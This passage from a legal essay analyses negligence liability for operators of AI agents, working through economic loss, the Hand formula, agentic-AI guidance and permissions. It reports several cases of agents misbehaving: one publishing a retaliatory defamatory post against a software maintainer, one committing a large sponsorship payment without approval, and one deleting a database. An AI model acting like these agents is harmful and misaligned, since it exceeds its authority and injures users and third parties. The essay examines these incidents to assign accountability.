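An operator may be more exposed to liability than a developer. The UKJT says that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise, and an operator has adapted a general model to a specific use. The travel agency knows which portals its agent can enter and that it reads emails from strangers. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that someone who develops or deploys AI could also be liable if they "had the power to prevent the misuse" and should have used it. The travel agency could have stopped the agent from acting on instructions in incoming mail. That brings it closer to the van driver than to Littlewoods, though the hotel, unlike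 the policeman, has suffered no physical injury.

### When the operator takes on responsibility

A defendant can also acquire a duty by assuming responsibility for someone, even without a contract. According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed responsibility if it has been issuing updates to address risks. The taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers who controlled and corrected Bitcoin software owed fiduciary duties to the owners of stolen coins. Fiduciary duties require loyalty and go further than a duty of reasonable care.

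This seems to reward developers for not fixing known faults. A&O Shearman thinks the danger is small, because a developer that does nothing makes harm more likely and could be in breach if a court still finds that it owed a duty.

A promise to an identified person is a firmer basis for an operator's duty of care than routine maintenance. Suppose that in May the hotel tells the travel agency about another wrongly cancelled booking, and the agency replies that it will review all future cancellations there. If the hotel then stops checking for itself, it can argue that the agency assumed responsibility for the June bookings. A general notice on the agency's website saying that the agency uses AI responsibly would probably not be enough.

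### When the only loss is money

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), the leading English case on pure economic loss, contractors digging up a road severed a power cable and cut off electricity to a steel factory for more than fourteen hours. The metal in the furnace lost £368 of its value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that batch. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could not start. The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400 profit lost because of the damage to the metal, but refused the £1,767 because that loss resulted only from the lack of power.

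Lord Denning gave practical reasons. People put up with power cuts, he said, and many insure against them or make up the lost work later. If everyone could sue for lost profits, one careless contractor might face endless claims, some of them inflated. One judge dissented because he saw no principled difference between the lost profits on the two sets of batches.

American courts had already adopted similar limits. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the US Supreme Court denied compensation to the company that had chartered the ship and lost the use of it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a careless audit of a borrower's accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan,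 2026) says the rule remains in force.

The rule would be a serious obstacle to claims by the car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS when a coding agent deleted its database. A rental firm that could not see its reservations during the outage resembles the steel factory without power. Even if the database counted as PocketOS's property, the rental firm would have lost only money, because the damaged property was not its own. The House of Lords confirmed in *The Aliakmon* (1986) that a claimant must have owned the property, or had a right to possess it, when the damage occurred.

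The main English exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client could pay its debts, received a favourable answer, and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information can owe a duty if they assume responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost, because the bank had said it gave the answer "without responsibility".

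*Hedley Byrne* suits an agent that answers questions better than one that only carries out actions. If the hotel had emailed to ask whether the walking club was really cancelling, and the agent had said yes, the hotel could argue that it relied on the travel agency's statement when it let the rooms to others. In the example the hotel didn't ask, so it might argue instead that the cancellation was itself a statement that the club no longer wanted its rooms. It would then have to show that the travel agency had assumed responsibility to the hotel for the truth of that statement.

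California has a wider exception. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to work on the heating and air conditioning of an airport building where J'Aire ran a restaurant. The work ran late and the restaurant lost business. The California Supreme Court allowed J'Aire to sue the contractor, although the two had no contract. The court considered how far the work was meant to affect the restaurant, how foreseeable and certain the restaurant's loss was, how closely the delay was connected to that loss, how blameworthy the contractor was, and whether liability would prevent future harm.

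Forty years later, in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court showed how limited this exception is. Gas had escaped from an underground storage site near Los Angeles for almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost customers. The court accepted that the businesses' losses were foreseeable but found no duty. It could see no workable line between shops near the leak and their suppliers, employees and more distant competitors. In *J'Aire*, the court explained, the claimant was meant to benefit from a particular transaction and suffered because the defendant carried it out carelessly.

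The hotel doesn't fit that description well. The choir's instructions concerned a reservation at the hotel, so the travel agency had the hotel in mind, but the cancellation wasn't meant to benefit the hotel. The walking club has an even weaker claim, because the instructions had nothing to do with it.

Only one hotel and one club lost money, and the portal's records identify both, so the fear of endless claims hardly applies. But courts apply the rule to types of relationship, and don't lift it just because a case has few victims. They also expect people to protect themselves by contract. The club can probably claim its extra costs from the hotel, which had agreed to provide the rooms. The hotel could then try to recover both losses from the portal company, if the portal's terms allow it. Neither claim requires proof that the travel agency was careless, and the agency might pay nothing.

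### Does deleting data damage property?

A claimant who can show damage to its own property avoids much of this difficulty, so it matters whether data counts as property that can be damaged. English courts have been reluctant to treat data as a physical thing. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher paid its fees. The Court of Appeal held that nobody could keep possession of a database in this way, because it is intangible. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows the courts to recognise property in some digital things that fit neither of the traditional categories of personal property. It does not list those things or specify whether carelessly deleting a file counts as damage.

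A claimant can instead argue that deleting the data damaged the disk that held it. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because he had altered the magnetic particles on computer disks. Parliament has since narrowed that offence for changes to computer contents, but a civil claimant can still make the physical argument by analogy. The argument is awkward for most businesses today because the disks that hold their data belong to a cloud provider, and those disks work as well after the deletion as before.

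American courts have disagreed on a similar question in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of function as physical damage after a power cut wiped programming from a distributor's computers. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. Both decisions depended on the wording of insurance contracts, so they are weak evidence of how a court would apply section 7. The section's definition refers to tangible belongings, which favours the appeals court's view.

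The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats the destruction or corruption of data as compensable damage, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help a business like PocketOS.

The hotel's position is worse than that of a company with a deleted database. The portal's database still works and accurately records a cancellation that should never have happened. The club lost its contractual right to ten rooms, and restoring the old record a week later would not have removed the other guests from four of them.

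### Reputation, privacy and the attack on a software maintainer

Defamation law has its own balance between reputation and free speech, and a general duty in negligence would upset that balance. In the United States, a claimant must show a false and defamatory statement of fact, publication to someone else, fault and damage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. To show fault, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In Canada, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, according to Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself*. English law is similar, though the claimant must show serious harm to reputation.

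Courts occasionally allow negligence claims for harm to reputation. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer owed a duty to a former worker when it wrote him a reference. That duty arose from their relationship, and a stranger attacked on an agent's blog has no comparable relationship with the operator.

The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, after he rejected its code because the task was reserved for human contributors. In a post on its blog, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent reported under the heading "Counterattack" that it had searched Shambaugh's record of contributions, written what it called a "scathing" post accusing him of hypocrisy, published it, and linked to it from the rejected request. It listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons.

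According to Shambaugh's own investigation, published on The Shamblog, the attack came eight hours into a continuous 59-hour run of activity. The operator later released the agent's personality file, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole", and said they did not know when the first line had appeared. The operator's statement, reproduced on The Shamblog, contains a confusing slip: "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The Decoder reports that the operator denies commissioning the post. After the criticism began, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

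The operator would struggle to argue that it merely failed to act, because it set up an agent that could post publicly and told it to answer people without asking first. A negligence claim would still be difficult, because Shambaugh suffered no physical harm and had no earlier relationship with the operator. American courts allow negligence claims for emotional distress only in limited situations, such as when the claimant was in physical danger.

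Defamation is the more natural claim, but accusing someone of ego or insecurity may be opinion, which American law protects. Shambaugh says the post also contained invented facts, and a claim would probably have to rest on those. Burges Salmon reports the UKJT's view that, in England, some of the usual defences would be unavailable for a wholly AI-generated statement that no human had reviewed. Leaving the post up could also count against the operator. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), the Court of Appeal held that a golf club's owners could be responsible for a verse they had failed to remove from its wall, although it found the verse was not defamatory. A more basic difficulty for Shambaugh is that the operator came forward anonymously.

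A defamation claim can also fail when the statement was published. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the statement had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned its users about errors. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the grounds as relatively conventional. Rathbun's post, by contrast, was on a public blog, and its readers had not agreed to any such warnings.

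Privacy law also has its own rules, though some American courts have allowed negligence claims. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer owed its staff a duty to protect personal data it had required them to provide and had stored on internet-connected computers. The court allowed them to claim purely financial losses. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), by contrast, the English High Court struck out a negligence claim after hackers attacked a retailer's systems, because data-protection legislation already governed the matter. It also rejected a claim for misuse of private information, since the retailer had only failed to keep the hackers out. An agent that emails a client file to the wrong person has itself disclosed the information, so the person named in the file would have a better argument for misuse.

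### Ramakrishnan's proposal for a wider duty

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks these limits produce indefensible results when an agent behaves like a human wrongdoer. In his example, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds an innocent person to do so. Under the ordinary rules, the model's developer would owe the victim no duty, however carelessly it had tested the model, because the victim lost only money. He calls such gaps "remedial black holes".

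Ramakrishnan compares the fraud to a parrot that escapes from a famous stock trader and repeats remarks about the market. The trader should not have to compensate a passer-by who buys shares on the parrot's advice. He argues that most people would see the fraudulent model differently, but the existing rule treats the two cases alike.

He considers a general duty to avoid economic loss far too broad. Even a duty not to enable fraud would go too far, since it could cover a programmer who teaches a teenager to code and later learns that the teenager has become a fraudster. A general duty to avoid emotional distress might make a developer liable for withdrawing a chatbot that users had grown attached to. He therefore proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same.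 Claimants would still have to prove carelessness, though he also suggests a rule that would make this easier.

Ramakrishnan offers several reasons. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less because of those promises. Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind widely shared ideas of wrongdoing, as with privacy. Courts are also more willing to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. Finally, developers made the agents and their dispositions. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee was a risk.

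The main objection is Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability. One model may serve millions of people, and a fault in it could produce the same fraud many times over. Ramakrishnan would limit the duty to certain kinds of behaviour. For fraud, he would start with victims who reasonably relied on the falsehood, and he is unsure about those who relied on it unreasonably. This excludes people harmed only indirectly, such as the victim's suppliers, but it does not limit total liability, because a single fraudulent announcement could still deceive thousands of investors. Schneier is less troubled by the cost, and accepts that some uses of agents may stop being commercially viable if companies are held responsible for what their agents say and do.

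Ramakrishnan proposes duties for developers and suggests only that similar, perhaps narrower, duties might apply to others in the supply chain. Some of his reasons apply to operators better than others. An operator such as a travel agency has made no promises to governments and did not train the model. But *Moore* concerned an organisation that put someone to work despite warning signs, and an operator that keeps using an agent after it has deceived people is in much the same position. Rathbun's operator also supplied instructions that may have shaped the agent's conduct.

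The hotel would gain little even if courts extended the duty to operators. A person in the agent's place who cancelled the wrong booking by mistake would have committed no intentional tort. The hotel would have a stronger case if the logs showed that the agent had identified the rooms as the walking club's and cancelled them anyway. A person who did that might be liable for deliberately interfering with the club's contract. A court would then have to decide whether text generated by a model can be treated as equivalent to a human intention.

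## What counts as reasonable care?

An operator that owes a duty of care has to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in its position, but it does not have to prevent every mistake its agent might make. Courts mostly decide which precautions are reasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, so operators will usually need to take more care over actions they cannot undo. No court appears to have set the standard for a web agent yet. The lawyers in IMDA's working group generally agreed that a business falls short if it puts too few safeguards on the things it controls, but they found it hard to say how many would be enough.

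If the hotel in the booking example persuades a court that the travel agency owed it a duty, the hotel must still show that the agency was careless.

### The reasonable person

The standard is objective, so the defendant's own opinion of the risk does not decide whether they took reasonable care. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a landowner built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would "chance it". The hay ignited and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person. The travel agency's sincere trust in its AI agent is therefore not a defence.

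Inexperience does not lower the standard of care either. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though the person she injured was teaching her to drive. On that approach, a business in its first week of using an agent has to be as careful as one that has run agents for a year.

### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of how to weigh a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A tug's crew adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges in New York harbour, and one barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose. It hit a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water.

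Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is careless if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). The harbour was crowded and the accident happened in working hours, so he held that the owner should have kept someone on board and had to bear part of the loss.

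The figures in this example are all invented. An agent performs 10,000 actions a year, 1,000 of them irreversible, and gets 1% of its actions wrong. A person can check an action in one minute, at a cost of $0.50, and catches 80% of the errors.

| | Irreversible actions | Reversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors a year | 10 | 90 |
| Loss from each error | $600 | $5 |
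| Expected loss without checks | $6,000 | $450 |
| Loss that checks would avoid | $4,800 | $360 |
| Cost of the checks | $500 | $4,500 |

Checking the irreversible actions costs $500 and avoids $4,800 of loss, so an operator that skips those checks is careless under the formula. Checking the rest costs $4,500 and avoids only $360, so the operator can leave them unchecked. The operator has to consider the two groups separately, because the combined figures would seem to justify checking everything. Checking all 10,000 actions would cost $5,000 and avoid $5,160 of loss, since the net saving of $4,300 on the irreversible actions slightly exceeds the net loss of $4,140 on the rest.

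The answer also depends on the agent's error rate. If it made one error in 1,000 instead of one in 100, checking the irreversible actions would avoid $480 in losses and still cost $500, so under the formula, reasonable care would no longer require it. But the operator would need evidence of the lower error rate.

The careful operator's checks still miss two of the ten serious errors each year, and those errors cost someone $1,200. If no other worthwhile precaution would have stopped them, the operator has taken reasonable care and is not liable for them in negligence.

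The wrong cancellation in the booking example cost the hotel and the walking club £2,640 between them. If a human check costs 50p and catches 80% of errors, it pays for itself when more than about one cancellation in 4,200 goes wrong this badly. The hotel may have an even better argument, because the travel agency could have had its software reject any cancellation whose booking number did not belong to one of its clients. Writing that rule might take an hour, and running it would cost almost nothing.

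The formula can also count against the person who was harmed, as it did against the barge's owner. If a reasonable hotel would have phoned the club to confirm before letting the rooms to other guests, a court could reduce the hotel's compensation. The lawyers in IMDA's group similarly asked whether owners of websites that agents use should now take measures against agents, such as CAPTCHA tests that try to keep automated visitors out. They thought the answer might change as agents become more common.

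### What the formula leaves out

Hand did not think judges could simply calculate the answer. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that the burden of care was the only one of the three quantities that anyone could ever put into numbers, and that often even that was impossible.

An operator doesn't know a new agent's error rate. The operator can estimate it by testing the agent or checking a sample of its work, but the estimate may be out of date as soon as the developer updates the model. A court could decide that an operator was careless simply because it didn't try to find out the error rate, especially if a short trial on old bookings would have revealed the problem.

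Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent could also wipe a client's records, at a cost of $1 million, and has taken 10,000 actions in a year without doing so. A common statistical rule of thumb is that an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). The agent's clean record is consistent with about three disasters a year, an expected loss of about $3 million. It is also consistent with a chance of one in a billion per action, an expected loss of $10 a year.

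A court can sometimes avoid the problem by looking at how easily the defendant could have removed the risk. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), a ship's crew let oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil later caught fire and damaged two other ships. The chance of a fire was small, but the Privy Council held the ship's operators liable because a reasonable engineer would have recognised the risk, and stopping the spill would have cost nothing. By the same reasoning, an operator whose agent does not need to delete records should not give it the power to do so, however unlikely a deletion seems.

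Multiplying averages also hides how software errors cluster. A clerk who misreads a calendar may cancel one booking before noticing the mistake, while an agent with the same misunderstanding can cancel hundreds in a few minutes. The harm from an agent therefore depends partly on how many actions it can take before anyone notices.

Some losses have no obvious price, such as the exposure of a medical letter or an attack on someone's reputation. It may also be unfair for the operator to save money on precautions while a stranger suffers the loss. English judges weigh much the same factors as Hand, but some give the cost of precautions less weight. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Balls had reached that road only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found that the club had not been careless. Lord Reid added that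 if the risk had been substantial, he would not have considered how hard it was to prevent, and the club should have stopped playing there. If an operator creates a substantial risk to strangers, a court may likewise give little weight to the cost of checking its agent.

### What other operators do

Courts also look at custom, meaning what others in the same trade normally do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings. Their owner argued that most tug companies did not supply radios. Hand, again the judge, accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and reliable, so the tugs should have had them.

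If most travel agencies let agents cancel bookings without review, that would help the defendant in the booking example but would not rule out liability. Operators have also had little time to form customs. A better comparison may be with safeguards already on the market. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, can be set to require a person's approval for certain technical steps, such as running commands. An operator would find it hard to argue that requiring approval before a cancellation was not technically possible at the time.

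English courts defer more to custom when the defendant is a professional. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. The House of Lords later added that those doctors' view must stand up to logical analysis. A solicitor or accountant who runs an agent could try to rely on this rule, but would first need to find a body of colleagues with a considered view about agents.

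### How much weight does published guidance have?

In many American states, breaking a safety statute can establish carelessness almost automatically if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred. Voluntary guidance has less force and is not conclusive for either side. A claimant can use it to show that the risk was known and a precaution was available, and a defendant can use it to show that they did what informed people recommended.

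Following official guidance can be a strong defence. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers had lost some of their hearing in factories where noise stayed within the limit in a government code of practice. The UK Supreme Court held, by three judges to two, that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when official thinking changed. Two larger companies had to act several years earlier because they understood the danger better.

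A court also has to judge conduct by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers had paralysed two patients. The hospital was not negligent, because nobody knew of that danger at the time of the injuries. In May 2026, IMDA advised against leaving agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, unsupervised for long periods. That advice is therefore weak evidence of what the operator of MJ Rathbun should have known in February, when that agent published its attack on a software maintainer.

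Singapore has the most detailed guidance for ordinary businesses. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance to organisations. IMDA published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The framework treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, much like Hand's P and L. Impact depends on factors such as access to sensitive data and whether the agent's actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems.

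One of its case studies resembles the worked example. The software company Dayos uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

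IMDA also recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs, and enforcing limits through access controls instead of written instructions that the model might not follow. For the travel agency, that favours the booking-number rule over a prompt telling the agent to be careful. IMDA then tells organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The company's own judgment would not decide a negligence claim, however, because a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have exposed strangers to that risk.

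Much of the work on agents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is unfinished. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme, begun in February, to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a possible project to apply identity standards to agents. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By late October it was publishing design principles in a blog series that includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). It is also preparing sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. A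 draft or a blog post can show that experts knew of a problem, but it is weak evidence that every reasonable operator had already solved it.

The most concrete American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents (which it calls "SI agents", for super intelligence), but it says they may also apply to deployers. It recommends giving agents minimal access, a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, and instructions that state the limits of the task. It also recommends designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points. A travel agency that followed this advice would not rely on a portal's terms of use to stop its agent from changing other people's bookings.

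The security industry's guidance concentrates on attackers. IMDA refers operators to a catalogue of threats from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, begins with attacks that redirect an agent's goal, for example through prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA, by contrast, define a "control incident" as one in which nobody told the agent to take the harmful action, so they treat prompt injection as a separate problem. An operator needs both kinds of guidance, because a fraudster might trick the travel agency's agent into cancelling the club's rooms, or the agent might confuse the club with the choir.

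Despite these differences, Singapore, the American agencies and OWASP all advise giving an agent no more access than its task requires. This is an old rule of computer security and usually places little burden on an operator, so one that ignored it would have trouble defending itself under either the Hand formula or a test based on expert opinion.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao's June 2026 paper proposes a more specific test, the "Reasonable Agent Standard", which would judge an agent by its design features. Yao presents it mainly as a standard for developers. Yao takes the idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people act together only if their plans fit together, they respond to each other, and each knows what the other is doing. In Yao's view, an agent cannot fully do this, but users behave as if it could and stop paying attention, so the design should make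 up for what the agent lacks.

The first commitment requires the agent to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before acting. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay that sum, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access does not authorise a five-figure commitment. The fault may therefore lie with whoever supplied or deployed the agent without a spending cap or an approval step, although a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority to pay could share the blame.

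Second, the agent must show its sources and state its uncertainty when people may rely on its answers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao would hold the developer responsible if the product presented the citations as real search results, and the lawyers responsible if they had ignored clear warnings to check them.

The third commitment is to check periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Yao illustrates this with a scenario, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, in which a companion chatbot drifts towards encouraging self-harm though the user never asked it to. The fourth is to keep reliable logs, so that a court can find where things went wrong.

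Yao's last example case, the MJ Rathbun attack, involves several of these failures. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom it knowingly gave the agent and whether it ignored warning signs. Putting an agent into autonomous mode may increase the user's share of the blame, but in Yao's view it does not excuse a design that lets the agent publish invented accusations.

A court could apply this standard by checking the code and logs for the required features, without deciding whether a model's answers were "reasonable". But a list of features can demand too much or too little. Yao's definition of a high-risk action includes anything that affects a third party. If all 9,000 reversible actions in the worked example affected third parties, a literal reading would require confirmations costing $4,500 to avoid $360 of loss. Yao elsewhere asks for checks in proportion to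 the risk, but this brings back the weighing that the list was supposed to simplify. Yao also accepts that users may click "approve" out of habit, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

Yao's treatment of operators is less convincing. Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to someone who hires an independent contractor and is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent abandons the goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic" of their own, and would hold the developer strictly liable instead of the user. Since a victim cannot sue software, the comparison protects strangers only if courts also accept the developer's liability. An operator may also have been careless in giving the agent more access than it needed, regardless of what the agent did with it.

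### Judging AI without asking what it intended

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should use objective standards for AI, which in practice means requiring the people who design and use it to reduce its risks to a reasonable level. They reason that many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended, but AI programs, at least those of 2024, do not have intentions as humans do. If liability required an intention, people could escape it by having a program act for them. Ayres and Balkin add that, in general, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

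Ayres and Balkin argue mainly from the purpose of subjective standards. American law protects someone who makes an honest mistake about a public figure, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. A program, they argue, has no freedom to protect and is not afraid of being sued. They consider the objection that the public also has an interest in receiving information, but reply that this interest does not protect deliberate lies by humans either.

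The proposal changes negligence claims less than it may seem to, because the standard for negligence is already objective. It also doesn't specify what to compare the agent with. The rule against a reduced duty suggests comparing it with a competent human clerk. But for defamation, Ayres and Balkin reject comparing a language model to a careless journalist and prefer to treat the model as a product that may have a defective design. If courts also treated the travel agency's agent as a product, the hotel would have to identify a better design or a missing safeguard, which is close to the Hand formula.

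The proposal would matter more for intentional wrongs. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If the agent had identified the rooms as the walking club's and cancelled them anyway, the hotel could use this presumption to argue that the interference was deliberate, without proving anything about the model's inner workings. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead have courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies.

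*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using a system's safety features as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. That could help the hotel, but a court would have to separate what the developer built from what the travel agency switched on, because a well-designed approval step would be little evidence that the agency was careful if the agency had disabled it.

### Consumers, businesses and laboratories

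The standard is objective, but it takes account of the kind of person who would normally do the activity. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a door handle himself, and a visitor fell when it came off. The English Court of Appeal expected the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job at home, not that of a professional contractor. It also said that some work is so specialised and dangerous that a careful householder would leave it to an expert.

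The lawyers in IMDA's group reached a similar position for consumers, proposing the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user" for a general-purpose agent sold to the public. They said such a user might tell the agent to ask before taking any high-impact step, as Alice did in their hypothetical case. They also listed monitoring, but doubted that users should have to watch the agent constantly, since that would defeat much of its purpose. A consumer who turns off the built-in approvals, or gives an experimental agent its own public accounts and leaves it running, looks more like a householder attempting specialist work.

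A business has chosen a particular use and can pay for advice, so it will usually have to do more. Some members of IMDA's group thought model developers should deal with general risks, while the business deals with those of its own use. A business that buys its agent from a supplier still has to take care. If it cannot see how the agent works, IMDA's framework advises it to ask for narrower credentials and records of the agent's actions, or to restrict what it uses the agent for. OCBC's private bank, for example, uses agents to draft reports on where customers' wealth comes from, but its staff make the decisions. Reasonable care may sometimes mean using ordinary software that follows fixed steps, which IMDA considers better suited to some tasks than an agent.

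A laboratory that tests its own agents knows more about how they fail than its customers do, and a court can require more care from it for that reason. In *Stokes v GKN* (1968), an English judge held that an employer with more than average knowledge of a risk may have to take more than average precautions. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also treats superior knowledge and skill as relevant. A laboratory also has good reason to keep an untested agent away from strangers' systems. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that laboratories use single-use computing environments where possible and test their controls before relying on them. They also suggest a way for affected outsiders to report problems. A small travel agency could provide this with an email address.

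### When not using AI is careless

Reasonable care can also require using more technology. The UKJT thinks that failing to use AI can sometimes be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owner of the tugs was at fault for not equipping them with a device that would have warned them of the storm. A professional could face the same criticism for not using an affordable, widely available AI tool that reliably caught a type of error people miss.

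This could affect operators of agents too, because software can check other software more cheaply than a person can. Suppose a program that compares each action with the client's original request costs $0.02 per action and catches half the errors. Using it on the 9,000 reversible actions would cost $180 and avoid $225 of loss. An operator could reasonably leave those actions unchecked when a check cost $0.50, but under the Hand formula it would now be careless to do so, unless handling the program's false alarms cost more than the $45 difference.

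## Whose permission does the agent need before it acts?

An agent usually needs permission from both the user and the owner of the website or computer system it acts on. Neither can give the other's permission. A shopper, for example, can't waive a shop's rules about software on its website. If either permission is missing, the operator may face a claim for hacking, breach of contract or trespass, and anyone the agent harmed may be able to use the missing permission as some evidence of carelessness. American courts have not settled how far a site can refuse an agent that its own customer has authorised. The leading case, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, is still in progress.

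### Two separate questions

In the booking example, the agent could have had both permissions, only one of them, or neither.

| What the agent does | Did the client authorise it? | Does the portal allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the choir's rooms after the choir asks it to | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels the choir's rooms after the choir asks only what cancelling would cost | No | Yes |
| Cancels the choir's rooms as asked, on a portal that bans AI agents | Yes | No |
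| Cancels the walking club's rooms | No | No |

Agency law offers a test for the client's permission. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. A court could adapt this test to software by asking what a sensible clerk would have understood from the same instruction. A clerk who read the choir's email would have felt free to cancel the choir's ten rooms, but nothing in the email concerned the walking club.

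A site owner can refuse permission in its terms of use, by blocking the software, or by telling the operator in writing to stop. American courts have given these refusals different weight.

### How Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, it takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests the pages from Amazon. Perplexity said that users' Amazon passwords also stay on their own devices (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

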